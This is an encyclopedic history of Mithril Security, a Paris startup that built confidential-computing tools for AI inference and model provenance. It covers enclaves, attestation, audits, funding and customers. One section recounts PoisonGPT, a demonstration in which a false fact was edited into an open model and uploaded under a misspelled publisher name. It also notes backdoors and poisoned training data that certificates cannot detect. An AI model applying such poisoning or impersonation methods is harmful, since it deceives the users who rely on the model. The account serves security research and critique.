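# Mithril Security: the history of a French confidential-AI startup

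## Founding in Paris and the first products, 2021 to early 2023

Daniel Huynh, Raphaël Millet and Mehdi Bessaa founded the startup Mithril Security in Paris in April 2021. In its first three years, the company built open-source software that let people send sensitive data to an AI model on someone else's computers without the computers' owner being able to read it. Its first product, BlindAI, ran small AI models for tasks such as recognising speech and reading X-rays. It later built BastionLab, which let outside researchers analyse a dataset they were not allowed to see. In 2023 the company turned to private chatbots, and in 2024 to AI agents that operate a web browser.

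Mithril set out to address a gap in ordinary encryption. A hospital that uses an online AI service can encrypt a scan on its own disk and in transit, but an ordinary model cannot work on encrypted data, so the service has to decrypt the scan first. While the model runs, the scan is readable in the memory of a machine that the hospital does not control, where an employee of the AI company, an administrator at the cloud provider or an intruder could copy it. Mithril chose a hardware remedy over purely mathematical ones. Homomorphic encryption computes directly on encrypted data, and multi-party computation splits a calculation among several parties so that none sees the whole input. Huynh, in *Introducing BlindAI, an Open-Source, Privacy-Friendly AI Deployment in Rust*, put both at thousands of times slower than ordinary processing.

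### One query, from the user's computer to an enclave and back

That remedy, called confidential computing, protects data during processing by doing the work in a secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that the machine's owner cannot look into. BlindAI used Software Guard Extensions (SGX), Intel's enclave technology for ordinary processors. Cybernetica's *An Overview of Vulnerabilities and Mitigations of Intel SGX and Intel TDX* (2025) describes SGX as a way to build secure applications without having to trust the machine's operating system.

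The slides *How to reconcile AI and privacy* (Huynh, June 2022) use the example of an AI model that checks a patient's chest X-ray for signs of Covid-19. The AI company first starts its server inside an enclave on a cloud machine. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and stops every other program from reading it, including the operating system and the cloud provider's management software.

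The user cannot see any of this remotely, and a dishonest operator could run an ordinary server and call it an enclave. So before sending the X-ray, the user's software requests an attestation, a signed report from the hardware that identifies the running code. The processor computes a cryptographic hash of the code in the enclave, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. It signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the chip's manufacturer supplied, as Trail of Bits explained in *Vulnerabilities in LUKS2 disk encryption for confidential VMs* (2025). The user's software then checks that the signature comes from a genuine Intel chip and that the fingerprint matches the one it expects. If either check fails, the software ends the connection without sending the X-ray.

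If both succeed, the two computers open an encrypted channel whose private key exists only inside the enclave. The X-ray travels through this channel to the enclave, which decrypts the image and runs the model. The answer ("No signs of Covid-19" in Huynh's slides) goes back encrypted through the same channel. Anyone who dumps the machine's memory during this process gets scrambled data.

Without attestation, users would have to take the operator's word for all of this. For that reason, the Confidential Computing Consortium (2023), the field's industry body, made attestation an explicit part of its definition of confidential computing. The consortium had earlier treated it as implied.

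Mithril's later products replaced SGX with the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which cloud providers offer in virtual form (vTPM) for rented machines. A TPM records a fingerprint of each piece of software that a machine loads as it starts, and signs the list on request. It can therefore attest to a whole machine, including one with graphics processors. Unlike SGX, it does not encrypt memory, so privacy depends on the recorded software giving administrators no way to access the data.

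### The founders

Huynh studied applied mathematics and data science at École Polytechnique and business at HEC Paris. He said in an AI Time Journal interview, *Building and Leading a Privacy-First Startup*, that his interest in privacy-preserving AI began at a 2019 workshop in Paris by OpenMined, a community that works in the field. In 2020 he studied homomorphic encryption, multi-party computation and confidential computing as an intern at Microsoft. While there he heard that a large health company had suffered a leak because an attacker had compromised one of its partners. He wondered whether a company could use a partner's service without letting the partner see its data.

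Millet had helped banks adopt AI services as a consultant. Huynh wrote in *Our Journey To Democratize Confidential AI*, a retrospective from about autumn 2023, that Millet had struggled to assess outside services without either weakening the bank's security or paying for a costly on-premises installation. Millet became chief operating officer, and Bessaa, who had worked with Huynh before, joined as chief technology officer. They set up the company remotely during the pandemic. In *Our Roadmap at Mithril Security*, written in 2022, Huynh referred to "our beginning in 2020". He presumably meant the idea, since his retrospective dates the company to April 2021.

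The founders soon made their first intern, Corentin Lauverjat, head of security. Huynh credits him with getting the first product out in under a year. Huynh wrote in *This Is Mithril Security* that by 11 February 2022, when the company opened its blog, the team had grown from 2 people to 18, with offices at Station F, a startup campus in Paris, and a place in the Berkeley SkyDeck accelerator. That year the company raised a pre-seed round, a small first sale of shares to outside investors. It had 15 employees in November 2022, according to HackerNoon's *Daniel Quoc Dung Huynh, An Entrepreneur Advocating for Open-Source Privacy-Friendly AI*. It is unclear whether the team had shrunk or the earlier figure included interns.

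### BlindAI

In that first blog post, Huynh announced that the company would publish BlindAI's code the following week. BlindAI was an inference server, software that runs trained models on new inputs. An AI company loaded its model into the server, and a small Python program on the user's computer did the attestation check, sent the data and received the result. The server accepted models in ONNX, a common file format into which developers can convert models from the main machine-learning toolkits.

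Mithril wrote the server in Rust, a programming language whose compiler prevents many of the memory errors that attackers exploit. It ran the model with tract, an existing Rust engine for small devices. Huynh valued tract's small size as much as its language, because any code inside the enclave could expose the data and therefore has to be trusted.

The company showed BlindAI transcribing speech, recognising faces, analysing documents and reading chest X-rays. Huynh's June 2022 slides compared four models running on the same Intel processor inside and outside an enclave.

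| Model | Task | Outside the enclave | Inside the enclave | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Text analysis | 49.7 ms | 58.0 ms | 17% |
| Wav2vec2 | Speech to text | 627.1 ms | 755.6 ms | 20% |
| Facenet | Face recognition | 44.7 ms | 46.3 ms | 3% |
| YOLOv5 | Object detection | 340.8 ms | 348.5 ms | 2% |

These are the company's own measurements. They are clearly better than the result Huynh reported in the AI Time Journal interview, which was that the server took about twice as long as an unprotected one on a small image model.

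The demonstrations were modest. A Microsoft tutorial on the company's community site showed how to transcribe a recording of "Hello world" with BlindAI on a rented Azure machine. The sample code connects in simulation mode, a test setting that skips the attestation check, so the exercise showed that a speech model could run on the server but did not test the privacy guarantee. A later example used COVID-Net, an open model for chest X-rays, which gave an 89 percent probability of Covid for a positive sample image. HackerNoon's profile mentions customers in healthcare, security, biometrics and advertising but names none. Huynh wrote in his 2022 roadmap that BlindAI still had some way to go before anyone could use it in production, and the company still called it a beta in 2023.

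Huynh later said the company moved on because SGX tied the product to Intel's processors and because those processors were too slow. A CPU was adequate for the models in the table, but the large language models that drew public attention after ChatGPT's release need graphics processors, which SGX does not cover. In the 2024 *Mithril Security Summer Update*, Millet called BlindAI "quite unrealistic" for such models.

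The lack of speed came from the processor around the enclave rather than the enclave itself. *Fortify Your Foundations* (2024) reports tests of two versions of Llama 2, a language model from Meta, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Running them inside SGX, or inside Intel's newer technology for protecting whole virtual machines, added less than 10 percent to the time they took on the same hardware without protection. BlindLlama, the successor Mithril built, dropped SGX in order to use graphics processors. BlindAI's public code was last changed in March 2024, and that autumn Lauverjat described it as "no longer actively maintained" in a post titled *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?*. A year after the last change, Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects, recorded about 500 GitHub stars for BlindAI.

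### Why the code had to be open, and what the auditors checked

An attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is safe. A server running code that secretly copied every X-ray to its owner would still produce a valid attestation, because the fingerprint would match that code. Mithril Security's *How does BlindAI protect your data?* compared the check to the checksum people use to confirm that a download is intact. Someone still has to read the program to judge whether it is safe, so the code has to be public.

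Mithril could have avoided some of this. SGX lets a user's software accept an enclave based on either the fingerprint of its exact code or the signature of the company that issued it. The signature is more convenient because it stays the same between versions. Mithril explained in *BlindAI Core Security Assessment* that it relied on the fingerprint because a signature would have made users "blindly trust all software we make". The choice fits the product's purpose, since a customer willing to trust the vendor has much less need of an enclave.

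BlindAI's code was public, but Lauverjat conceded in *BlindAI Passes an Independent Security Audit by Quarkslab* that few users have the time or expertise to review it. Mithril therefore hired Quarkslab, a French security firm that had already published research on SGX. The audit lasted 40 days, between January and March 2023. The auditors, Goudarzi, Aumaitre and Tofighi Shirazi (2023), reviewed the known attacks on SGX, modelled the threats to BlindAI, and then tested the server against those threats.

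The auditors reported one low-severity vulnerability and seven weaknesses that they classed as informational. The vulnerability allowed a user to exhaust the server's memory and stop it working by uploading many models. Mithril restricted uploads to administrators and pointed out that SGX is meant to keep a service's data private and its code unaltered, but not to keep the service running. Most of the informational weaknesses concerned code quality, such as careless error handling and dependence on a library that its author no longer maintained. The auditors concluded that they had found "nothing critical or exploitable in the end".

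The audit's scope was narrow, though. It excluded Mithril's hosted service, the BlindAI API, and the company's unfinished support for Nitro, Amazon's enclave technology. The code that the auditors tested was also largely new. It used a different SGX programming toolkit and different networking software from the 2022 release, and its repository dates from 16 January 2023. A good result for that version is therefore weak evidence about the one that people had been trying out for the previous year.

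The program on the user's computer was also out of scope. This was the most important omission, because that program checks the attestation, and if it skips a step, even the strongest enclave gives no protection. Goudarzi and colleagues recommended hardening it. Mithril had reason to know the danger, since in June 2022 its team had reported a serious flaw in the attestation check of Apache Teaclave, another open-source project built on SGX. Lauverjat described the flaw in *Identifying a Critical Attestation Bypass Vulnerability in Apache Teaclave*, published shortly before the project fixed it in March 2023.

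The company described the audit more favorably over time. In 2023 Lauverjat wrote that the auditors had found "no major issues or vulnerabilities", and the company's technical response listed all the findings by severity. In the summer of 2024 Millet wrote that Quarkslab "found no vulnerabilities" and that the review "confirms the security of BlindAI". Millet's first statement is wrong, since the auditors' table lists a vulnerability, though a minor one that exposed nobody's data. The second is too strong because the audit tested only one version of the server.

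### BastionLab

By late 2022 Huynh considered the work on BlindAI mostly done, and the company had built BastionAI, a tool for training models on confidential data from several owners by pooling it inside an enclave. But users told Mithril that they often didn't need deep learning. Huynh reported in *Introducing BastionLab* that they wanted to let outsiders explore a dataset and compute statistics on it without handing it over.

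In *Jupyter Notebooks Are Not Made for Sensitive Data Science Collaboration*, Huynh imagined a hospital in 2020 with records of 1,000 Covid patients, including their age, sex and medical conditions. The hospital asks an outside data scientist to find which factors are associated with a higher risk of death, but insists that no record leave the building. The usual arrangement is to give the data scientist a Jupyter notebook, an interactive page for running code, on the hospital's server. The notebook accepts any code, so a single command can copy the whole file to the data scientist's laptop. If the hospital blocks outgoing connections, the data scientist can still print the records in batches and save what appears on the screen.

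BastionLab limited the visitor to queries from a restricted list of operations, and the server checked each one against a policy that the hospital had set beforehand. In Huynh's example, the policy allowed any result that combined data from at least 10 people, such as the average age of the patients who died. A request to see the first five rows would break this rule. The hospital could choose to allow and log queries that broke the rule, refuse them, or hold them until a member of staff decided.

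This reversed BlindAI's assumption that the user needed protection from the machine's owner. BastionLab's security guide, *Scenario*, describes a hospital that owns the machine and distrusts the visitor. In that case an enclave adds little, and security depends almost entirely on the filter.

A minimum group size is a weak filter by itself. Suppose the visitor asks how many of the 40 patients over 80 died, and then asks the same about patients between 80 and 96, knowing that only one patient is older. Both groups are large enough to pass, and subtracting one answer from the other reveals whether that one patient died. Differential privacy is the standard defence. It adds random noise to each answer, in an amount that keeps any one person's record from making much difference to what the visitor sees. Formally, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person, and any set S of possible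 answers, the randomised query M must satisfy

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

where a smaller ε means stronger privacy and noisier answers.

Mithril found differential privacy hard to build. One patient changes a count by at most one, so a little noise is enough to hide that patient. A single unusual record can change a sum or a maximum much more, and joining two tables can copy one person into many rows. Each operation needs its own analysis, and the privacy loss from successive queries adds up. In his retrospective, Huynh wrote that the technical reason BastionLab failed was the great complexity added by making every operator differentially private. He also described BastionLab there as a tool that would enforce differential privacy, but it did not do so at launch, and both of his introductory posts list the feature among future plans.

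His other reason was that he thought the market was not yet mature enough for sharing private data with outside parties. This is harder to assess, because requests from the same users had prompted the product. Hospitals may well have wanted such a tool but been unwilling to trust a young company's software with patient records, particularly before its main mathematical safeguard existed. By September 2023 Mithril had stopped developing and supporting BastionLab.

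## Funding and the move to private language models, 2022 to 2024

In May 2023, a few months before it dropped BastionLab, Mithril announced that it had raised €1.2 million for a different product, BlindBox. BlindBox was meant to let companies use large language models without showing their data to whoever ran the models. Over the following year the company built two more products on the same idea, BlindLlama and BlindChat. None of the three seems to have gone beyond an early version.

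### The pre-seed round

According to Help Net Security's *Mithril Security raises €1.2 million to protect data privacy in AI*, three funds led the round: CyberImpact, a French cybersecurity fund; Polytechnique Ventures, which backs companies connected to Huynh's old school; and ITFarm, a Japanese fund in Silicon Valley that had invested in Zoom. The UC Berkeley incubator had also invested when Mithril joined its programme.

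At least some of this money arrived well before the announcement. Polytechnique Ventures (2023) already listed Mithril among its recent investments on 28 March. In his retrospective, Huynh dated the round to 2022 and wrote that it had paid for full-time technical staff, including two for the security team. The company probably raised the money in 2022 and announced it the next spring, when ChatGPT had made the subject topical.

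Published totals range from $1.3 million to $2.6 million, but most of them seem to describe the same round. The €1.2 million figure comes from the company, which also published it on its blog. Nordic 9's *Mithril Security raises €1.2M in a pre-seed round* (2023) converts it to $1.31 million and names Auriga Partners instead of CyberImpact. Mithril Security's *Internship*, a later job advertisement, gives $1.4 million, and exchange rates could explain the difference. The $2.6 million total has no first-hand source. It appears in SPEEDA Edge's *Mithril Security*, a database entry that describes only one round, of $1.3 million. Since the total is exactly twice that amount, the database may have counted the round twice.

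In the announcement, Millet said the company was preparing a second funding round for the end of 2023. He wanted Mithril to do for data sent to outside AI services what HTTPS, the standard for encrypted web pages, had done for browsing. That required customers in North America as well as Europe, and Huynh had moved to California a few months earlier to look for them.

There is no sign that the second round took place. ZoomInfo's *How Much Did Mithril Security Raise?* lists a single round, and the job advertisement, which mentions work from late 2023 and after, refers only to pre-seed money. Sifted's *Secretive AI startup H Company releases series of new agents* (2025) reported the next known deal, the sale of the whole company to H Company, a Paris developer of AI agents.

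### Why ChatGPT changed the plan

Mithril had pitched its early products to hospitals and banks, many of which did not yet have the problem the products were meant to solve. ChatGPT brought that problem to almost every office, because employees could paste in a contract or a page of source code and get useful work back. Huynh cited a study by the consultancy BCG and the Wharton business school in which consultants using GPT-4 finished 12 percent more tasks, worked 25 percent faster and produced better results.

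Huynh worried that the provider's staff or an intruder could read users' messages, and that the provider could train its next model on those messages, which the model might then repeat to another customer. Huynh noted in *Introducing BlindLlama, Zero-Trust AI APIs With Privacy Guarantees & Traceability* that several large companies had banned their staff from using such services by the time Mithril launched BlindLlama.

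A company could avoid both risks by running an open model on machines it controlled. But that took engineers and money, and it cut the company off from specialist providers. Employees without technical skills could no longer just sign up for a tool. Mithril wanted to offer the convenience of a hosted service with the privacy of running the model in-house.

### BlindBox

Besides its problems with speed, BlindAI had a single file format that made it awkward to include the code that prepares a recording for a speech model or cleans up the transcript. Huynh wrote in *Announcing Blindbox, a Secure Infrastructure Tooling to Deploy LLMs* that it was also hard to develop and maintain software within an enclave's constraints.

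BlindBox instead accepted any Docker image, a standard package containing a program and everything it needs to run. A software company used BlindBox's command-line tool to add a layer of restrictions to its image and deploy it in a confidential container on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The container ran on AMD processors with SEV-SNP, which encrypts the memory of a whole virtual machine, so ordinary software could run inside it without being rewritten.

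The added layer controlled who could query the program and which network connections the program could open. Both sets of rules were part of the attestation, so a customer could check them before sending anything. With BlindAI, someone had to read the server's code to be sure that it did not copy the data elsewhere. BlindBox let a vendor keep its program secret, because even a program written to steal data would have no connection through which to send it. The customer still had to trust the layer itself, which Mithril published as open source.

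Mithril's examples for BlindBox included Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, and a model that completes computer code. The product was unfinished, and Mithril Security's *Welcome to BlindBox!* included the warning "Do not use in production!" The public repository, Mithril Security's *BlindBox* (2023), dates from April 2023 and was last changed that November. By September, four months after announcing a funding round to build BlindBox, the company had added a note to the launch post pointing readers to BlindLlama.

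### BlindLlama and the missing graphics processor

BlindLlama served the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. A model of that size needs graphics processors, which BlindBox's encrypted containers did not cover. Nvidia had designed a confidential mode for its H100 processor, but Millet wrote that no Nvidia processor with that option was available when the work began in mid-2023. In May 2025, *Mind the Trust Gap*, from Stanford's Hazy Research group, still described such processors as "finally available through Azure".

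Mithril's workaround was to use the vTPM that came with ordinary rented machines. The company first removed the usual ways to see inside the server, including remote login and logs. It then had to prove to users that this locked-down server was the one answering them.

Mithril Security's *Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs)* describes how BlindLlama adds fingerprints of the server's code, the model's weights and the server's TLS certificate to the vTPM's signed list of the software loaded at startup. The TLS certificate identifies the server when it opens an encrypted connection. The user's software checks the signature and the fingerprints, then confirms that the certificate on the list belongs to the server it is connected to. Without the certificate check, a dishonest server could present a genuine machine's signed list as its own and collect the user's messages.

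At first, the chain lacked proof that the signing key belonged to a real Azure vTPM. The user's software needs this proof because anyone can create a key and use it to sign a list. Huynh wrote in his launch post that the cloud provider endorsed the signature, but Mithril warned in its technical pages that Azure did not yet provide a signed endorsement. The company seems to have solved this later. Millet wrote in *Choosing your GPU stack to deploy Confidential AI* that it had chosen Azure because Microsoft was willing to supply the certificate needed to verify the key.

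Even when complete, the design protected users from fewer parties than an enclave does. Mithril Security's *Trust model* lists three parties that can endanger a user's data: the company offering the AI service, the cloud provider and the makers of the hardware. BlindLlama protected against only the first. It could stop a Mithril employee, or a thief who had stolen that employee's password, from reading a prompt. But the data sat unencrypted in memory, and Millet acknowledged that someone could copy it through the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones. This left users exposed to Microsoft, which ran the hypervisor, and to any intruder who took it over. The hypervisor also supplied the vTPM, so users depended on the cloud provider for the proof as well as the machine.

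| Design | Graphics processors | Encrypts memory | Meant to keep out the AI company | Meant to keep out the cloud provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlindAI (Intel SGX) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| BlindBox (AMD SEV-SNP) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| BlindLlama (vTPM) | Any model | No | Yes | No |
| H100 in confidential mode, with AMD SEV-SNP or Intel TDX | H100 only | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the cloud allows full attestation |

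Mithril called all of these designs enclaves. In the usual sense of the word, BlindLlama was not one.

The weaker protection worked with any graphics processor and did not slow the model down. Millet said that the H100's confidential mode reduced throughput by less than 5 percent, but that most cloud providers had not enabled all the features needed for independent attestation. With some providers, the customer had to rely on the provider's own verification service, and so still had to trust the provider. Mithril had added AMD SEV-SNP support to its operating system by then but had not published the code.

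Mithril Security's *Welcome to BlindLlama!* compared the product's security to that of Azure OpenAI Services, Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI's models. The comparison is fair, and it shows how narrow the market was, because a customer who trusted Microsoft could already buy a stronger model there. BlindLlama mainly helped smaller AI companies make a similar offer by showing customers that they needed to trust only Microsoft.

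Mithril planned three releases. The alpha, due in early September 2023, had no working attestation, so users had to trust the company's privacy claims. A beta with attestation was due in October, and a version ready for an outside audit was due in December. On the page listing these dates, Mithril told users not to send confidential information in the meantime. The company later removed the timetable from the page but kept the warning, and there is no evidence that it ever released the audit-ready version.

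### BlindChat

Mithril built BlindLlama for programmers and BlindChat, a web-based assistant like ChatGPT, for everyone else. It offered BlindChat in two forms.

The main version sent the user's messages to BlindLlama. The other, BlindChat Local, had no server. It downloaded a small model into the browser, ran it on the user's computer and stored the conversations there. This gave the simplest privacy guarantee of any Mithril product, because the messages never left the device. But the download was large, the user's computer had to do the processing, and a model small enough for a browser was much less capable than Llama 2 70B. Mithril Security's *Confidential and trustable AI solutions* recommended the server version for the best performance.

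When Huynh wrote his retrospective in autumn 2023, anyone could try the browser version, and the server version had a sign-up list for its alpha. The company promised BlindChat's users "cryptographic guarantees" that not even its administrators could see their messages. This promise was premature, since the company was still telling BlindLlama's users not to send anything confidential. In summer 2024, Millet promised a second version of BlindChat that would let users inspect the attestation.

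### The OpenAI grant

In June 2023, OpenAI opened a $1 million Cybersecurity Grant Program to support defensive uses of AI. It offered grants in multiples of $10,000, as API credits, direct funding or other support. Mithril won one, but neither company has disclosed the grant's size or form.

The grant paid for a second version of BlindLlama. The first could deploy only a single Docker container, but large online services usually use many, which a system called Kubernetes starts, connects and replaces. Huynh wrote in *Mithril Security is supported by OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant to build Confidential AI* that the company would extend its protections to such services on Azure. The company promised a stripped-down operating system, software to attest everything running on it, and a Python program for users, all with open code.

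Mithril published the result, and OpenAI's *Empowering defenders through our Cybersecurity Grant Program* (2024) featured it among selected projects from the programme, which had drawn more than 600 applications. OpenAI called it a proof of concept, and Mithril's own instructions, *Quick tour for BlindLlama-v2 OpenAI* (2023), open with "This is a prototype". The instructions show how to serve the smallest Llama 2 model, or the much older GPT-2, on a rented machine with an Nvidia A100. The code attracted little interest from other developers, and by April 2025 it had 12 GitHub stars and no forks.

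The grant is good evidence that OpenAI found the idea worth exploring, but nothing indicates that OpenAI used the software in its own services.

### The named customers

Mithril's best-documented customer was Avian, a Danish company whose software helps investigators search emails, scanned papers and photographs. Avian's clients include police, intelligence and defence organisations in Scandinavia. It had sold the software only for installation on clients' own machines, few of which could run a language model. According to Mithril Security's *Mithril x Avian*, the two companies built a cloud version on AMD's encrypted virtual machines, so that investigators could ask a chatbot about their documents without exposing the documents to Avian.

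Mithril Security's *Bringing Transparency and Privacy in AI* mentions two more companies. Auxlia, which makes AI that detects dangerous objects at airports, had to install its model on customers' computers and used an enclave to stop customers from copying it. Scille, a French maker of encrypted file-sharing software, called Mithril's technology "one obvious choice" for developing a private search tool, but the quote doesn't show whether Scille finished the tool.

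The medical example is weaker than Mithril suggested. In the BlindBox launch post, Huynh wrote that the company had been using Whisper to help transcribe doctors' voice notes for Britain's National Health Service. In the same post, the director of Tramscribe, the startup behind the project, said only that BlindBox "could" provide the privacy the health service needed. Mithril Security's *Mithril X Tramscribe* describes a collaboration to develop such a tool, but there is no evidence that any hospital adopted the tool.

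These testimonials show that companies had the problem Mithril described and were willing to endorse its solution publicly. They contain no prices, contract lengths or numbers of users, and the company has published no revenue figures. Some of the projects may have been paid pilots and others free trials.

### Confidential AI at larger companies

Larger companies have since adopted the idea. On 16 September 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere added confidential computing to Model Vault, its service for running models on machines reserved for a single customer. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that the option encrypts data in the memory of both the main processor and the Nvidia graphics processors. Cohere promises that neither it nor the cloud provider can read a customer's prompts. Mithril set out to offer almost exactly this in 2023 but could not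 get the hardware that Cohere uses.

The worry about leaks has also lasted. Kerner cites reports that Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton restricted their use of Anthropic's models that month, after Anthropic changed its rules on keeping customers' data. Anthropic had studied the technology, and its *Confidential Inference Paper* sets out principles for building such a service. Nvidia now publishes a design for Auxlia's problem. In its *Trust & Threat Model*, the model's owner ships the model encrypted, and a separate service releases the key only to a machine that passes attestation.

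Mithril was right that companies would want this protection, but it is less clear whether they would pay a separate supplier for it. Cohere charges nothing extra for the confidential option, which suggests it sees privacy as a way to sell its models. A company like Mithril, with no model of its own, would have to charge for something its larger competitors include for free. At least one startup, Tinfoil, is trying to do this. It will place any Docker image in an enclave, as BlindBox did, and can add Nvidia's confidential graphics processors (Tinfoil, 2026).

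The engineering has proved difficult even for much larger companies. Meta built a system called Private Processing so that WhatsApp users could have AI summarise their encrypted messages without Meta reading them. It uses AMD SEV-SNP and Nvidia's confidential processors. Before the launch, Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to audit it. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, published by the firm, reports 28 issues, eight of them high-severity.

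One of the flaws was that the system loaded a settings file after taking the fingerprint of its code. A dishonest Meta employee could have used that file to make the server load a malicious program that copied every message. The attestation would still have looked valid, because the fingerprint covered only the original code.

Another flaw was that the server's attestation contained nothing specific to the current connection. An attacker who broke into one enclave once could steal its attestation and encryption keys and reuse them indefinitely on a fake server. Meta fixed this by including in each attestation a random number that the user's device had just generated. Mithril's description of BlindLlama suggests a similar gap. BlindLlama's server prepared an attestation file to send to users, and the listed checks include the certificate but no fresh random number.

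Meta fully fixed 16 of the issues, partly fixed four, and left eight minor ones unfixed with a written justification for each. Trail of Bits concluded that the basic technology was sound but that security depended on "getting hundreds of details right", and expected other teams to make the same mistakes. Meta could pay specialists to find them before any user was at risk. Mithril had also commissioned an audit of BlindAI, but it appears never to have commissioned one of BlindBox or BlindLlama.

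## Model provenance and hardware-backed governance, 2023 to 2024

Mithril's privacy products let users check which program was handling their data. In July 2023 the company began applying the same technique to let users check where an AI model came from. It drew attention to the need for such checks with PoisonGPT, a language model that it had altered and published under a misleading name. It then built AICert, which certifies how a developer trained a model, and AIGovTool, which lets owners control their models on customers' machines. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, supported both tools.

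### PoisonGPT

*PoisonGPT* describes how Huynh and Hardouin changed one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. They used ROME, a published editing method that makes a small change to the weights in one layer. When asked who first set foot on the moon, the edited model, also called PoisonGPT, named Yuri Gagarin. It answered questions on other subjects much as before.

The team uploaded the model to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, under the name "EleuterAI", a misspelling of EleutherAI. According to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI 'Supply Chain' Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023), the page warned that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only. The page did not mention the false fact.

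Huynh and Hardouin ran both versions of the model on a benchmark called ToxiGen to see whether a routine test would catch the change. Their accuracy differed by only 0.1 percent. This is weak evidence that routine tests would miss the change, because ToxiGen tests whether a model recognises hateful statements, and they reported no other benchmark. But their conclusion is probably right, because a benchmark can only catch a false fact that it covers, and an attacker can choose one that it doesn't.

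Hugging Face disabled the model after more than 40 downloads. Mithril had been in contact with the site beforehand but had not said it would upload the model there. Brigitte Tousignant, Hugging Face's head of communications, told Vice that intentionally deceptive content broke the site's rules, and called Mithril's framing "an advertisement for their company". The post invited readers to join a waiting list for AICert, near the top and again at the end. Huynh replied that most of the people who downloaded the model probably knew about the edit, and that more coordination would have helped "to properly market our findings".

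A commercial motive doesn't make the demonstration wrong. The team published its code so that others could repeat the edit. Tousignant agreed that the origin of models and data was a key issue and that existing ways of examining models could miss important behaviour.

A better objection is that AICert addressed only half of the attack. Huynh and Hardouin conceded that the false name relied on users mistyping the real one, and that Hugging Face already stopped outsiders from uploading to EleutherAI's real page. Training certificates matter more when a publisher uses its own name but lies about how it made the model.

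Criminals have since used the impersonation part of this attack. In May 2026 the security firm HiddenLayer found a copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model that removes personal details from text, under another publisher's name. Its *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the page had over 200,000 downloads and contained a program that stole information from Windows computers. The impostor had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, and Hugging Face later disabled the page (The Hacker News, 2026).

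Such attacks seem rare across the site. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories and found five malicious models, downloaded 2,428 times in total. The main campaign again distributed Windows malware. But a scan for hidden programs would not detect a model like PoisonGPT, in which only the weights were altered.

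### One fine-tuning run with AICert

A buyer can sometimes check where an ordinary program came from by rebuilding it from its source code and comparing the two. This rarely works for AI models. Training with the same code and data produces different weights each time because of small random differences in the hardware and software, and retraining a large model is too expensive. A developer can therefore publish everything about a model and still be unable to prove that the published data produced it.

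AICert recorded the training as it happened. It covered only fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on new data. The sample run in the code repository, Mithril Security's *AICert* (2023), fine-tunes TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on about 2,000 example instructions.

The developer first writes a configuration file that specifies the training settings and the exact versions of the model and dataset. AICert then rents a machine with a GPU on Microsoft's Azure cloud and starts it from a fixed operating-system image. As the machine starts, its vTPM, the virtual security module that BlindLlama also used, records a hash of each piece of software.

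Next, AICert's server downloads the model and the dataset, hashes them and adds the hashes to the vTPM's record. It runs the training in a container with no outside connection, so the training program cannot fetch any other data. When the training ends, the server hashes the new weights and adds that hash too. The vTPM then signs the whole record, and AICert returns it to the developer as a certificate, according to Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview*.

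The vTPM keeps these hashes in registers that software can add to but not overwrite. Each addition combines the new measurement with what the register already holds:

new value = hash(old value ‖ new measurement)

where ‖ means joining the two together. A developer who regretted using a dataset could not remove its hash from the record without restarting the machine, and so losing the record of the run.

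The vTPM only signs a list of hashes and has no part in the training, so the link between the data and the weights depends on the software on that list. A buyer who knows that the machine was running AICert's server, and that this server trains only on the inputs it has hashed, can conclude that the weights came from those inputs.

### What a buyer can check

AICert's verification tool does part of the checking, and Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules* leaves the rest to the buyer.

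| Recorded in the certificate | How the buyer checks it |
|---|---|
| Firmware, operating system and AICert's server | The tool compares the hashes with known values |
| Starting model, dataset and settings | The buyer compares the hashes with those of the claimed inputs |
| Finished weights | The buyer hashes the model received and compares |
| Amount of computing used | The buyer reads the figure that the training software reported |

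AICert worked well for detecting changes made to a model after it was certified. If a company published a fine-tuned model with a certificate and someone then edited a false fact into the weights, as Mithril did to GPT-J-6B, the hash of the edited weights would no longer match the certificate, and a buyer who checked would notice.

If the company training the model adds a few hundred documents stating that Gagarin walked on the moon, AICert hashes the documents, trains on them and issues a valid certificate. It also issues one if the training code contains a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Mithril Security's *Welcome to AICert!* acknowledged this and left it to users or the wider community to inspect the data and code.

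The restriction to fine-tuning left a larger gap, because the certificate identified the starting model but contained no evidence of how it was made. A developer could have fine-tuned PoisonGPT and received a valid certificate for the result. A careful buyer might have recognised PoisonGPT's name, but only because Mithril had announced what was wrong with the model.

Mithril claimed more for AICert in its advertising than in its documentation. On its product page, *AICert*, the company offered to "prove absence of copyrighted data" and of biased data. A hash cannot prove either, because someone still has to read the dataset and judge its contents, and nobody could do so for the data used to train the starting model. In *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, a joint article by FLI and Mithril, Aguirre and Millet (2024) wrote that a verifier could confirm that fine-tuning "did not introduce any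 backdoors", but later conceded that the project did not yet address how to detect poisoned models and datasets.

The tool also worked only on Azure. Because it did not keep inputs confidential, it could be used only with data that was publicly available online. This ruled out many likely customers, since companies often fine-tune models on private records. In the summer of 2024, Millet hoped to add confidential fine-tuning within 12 months.

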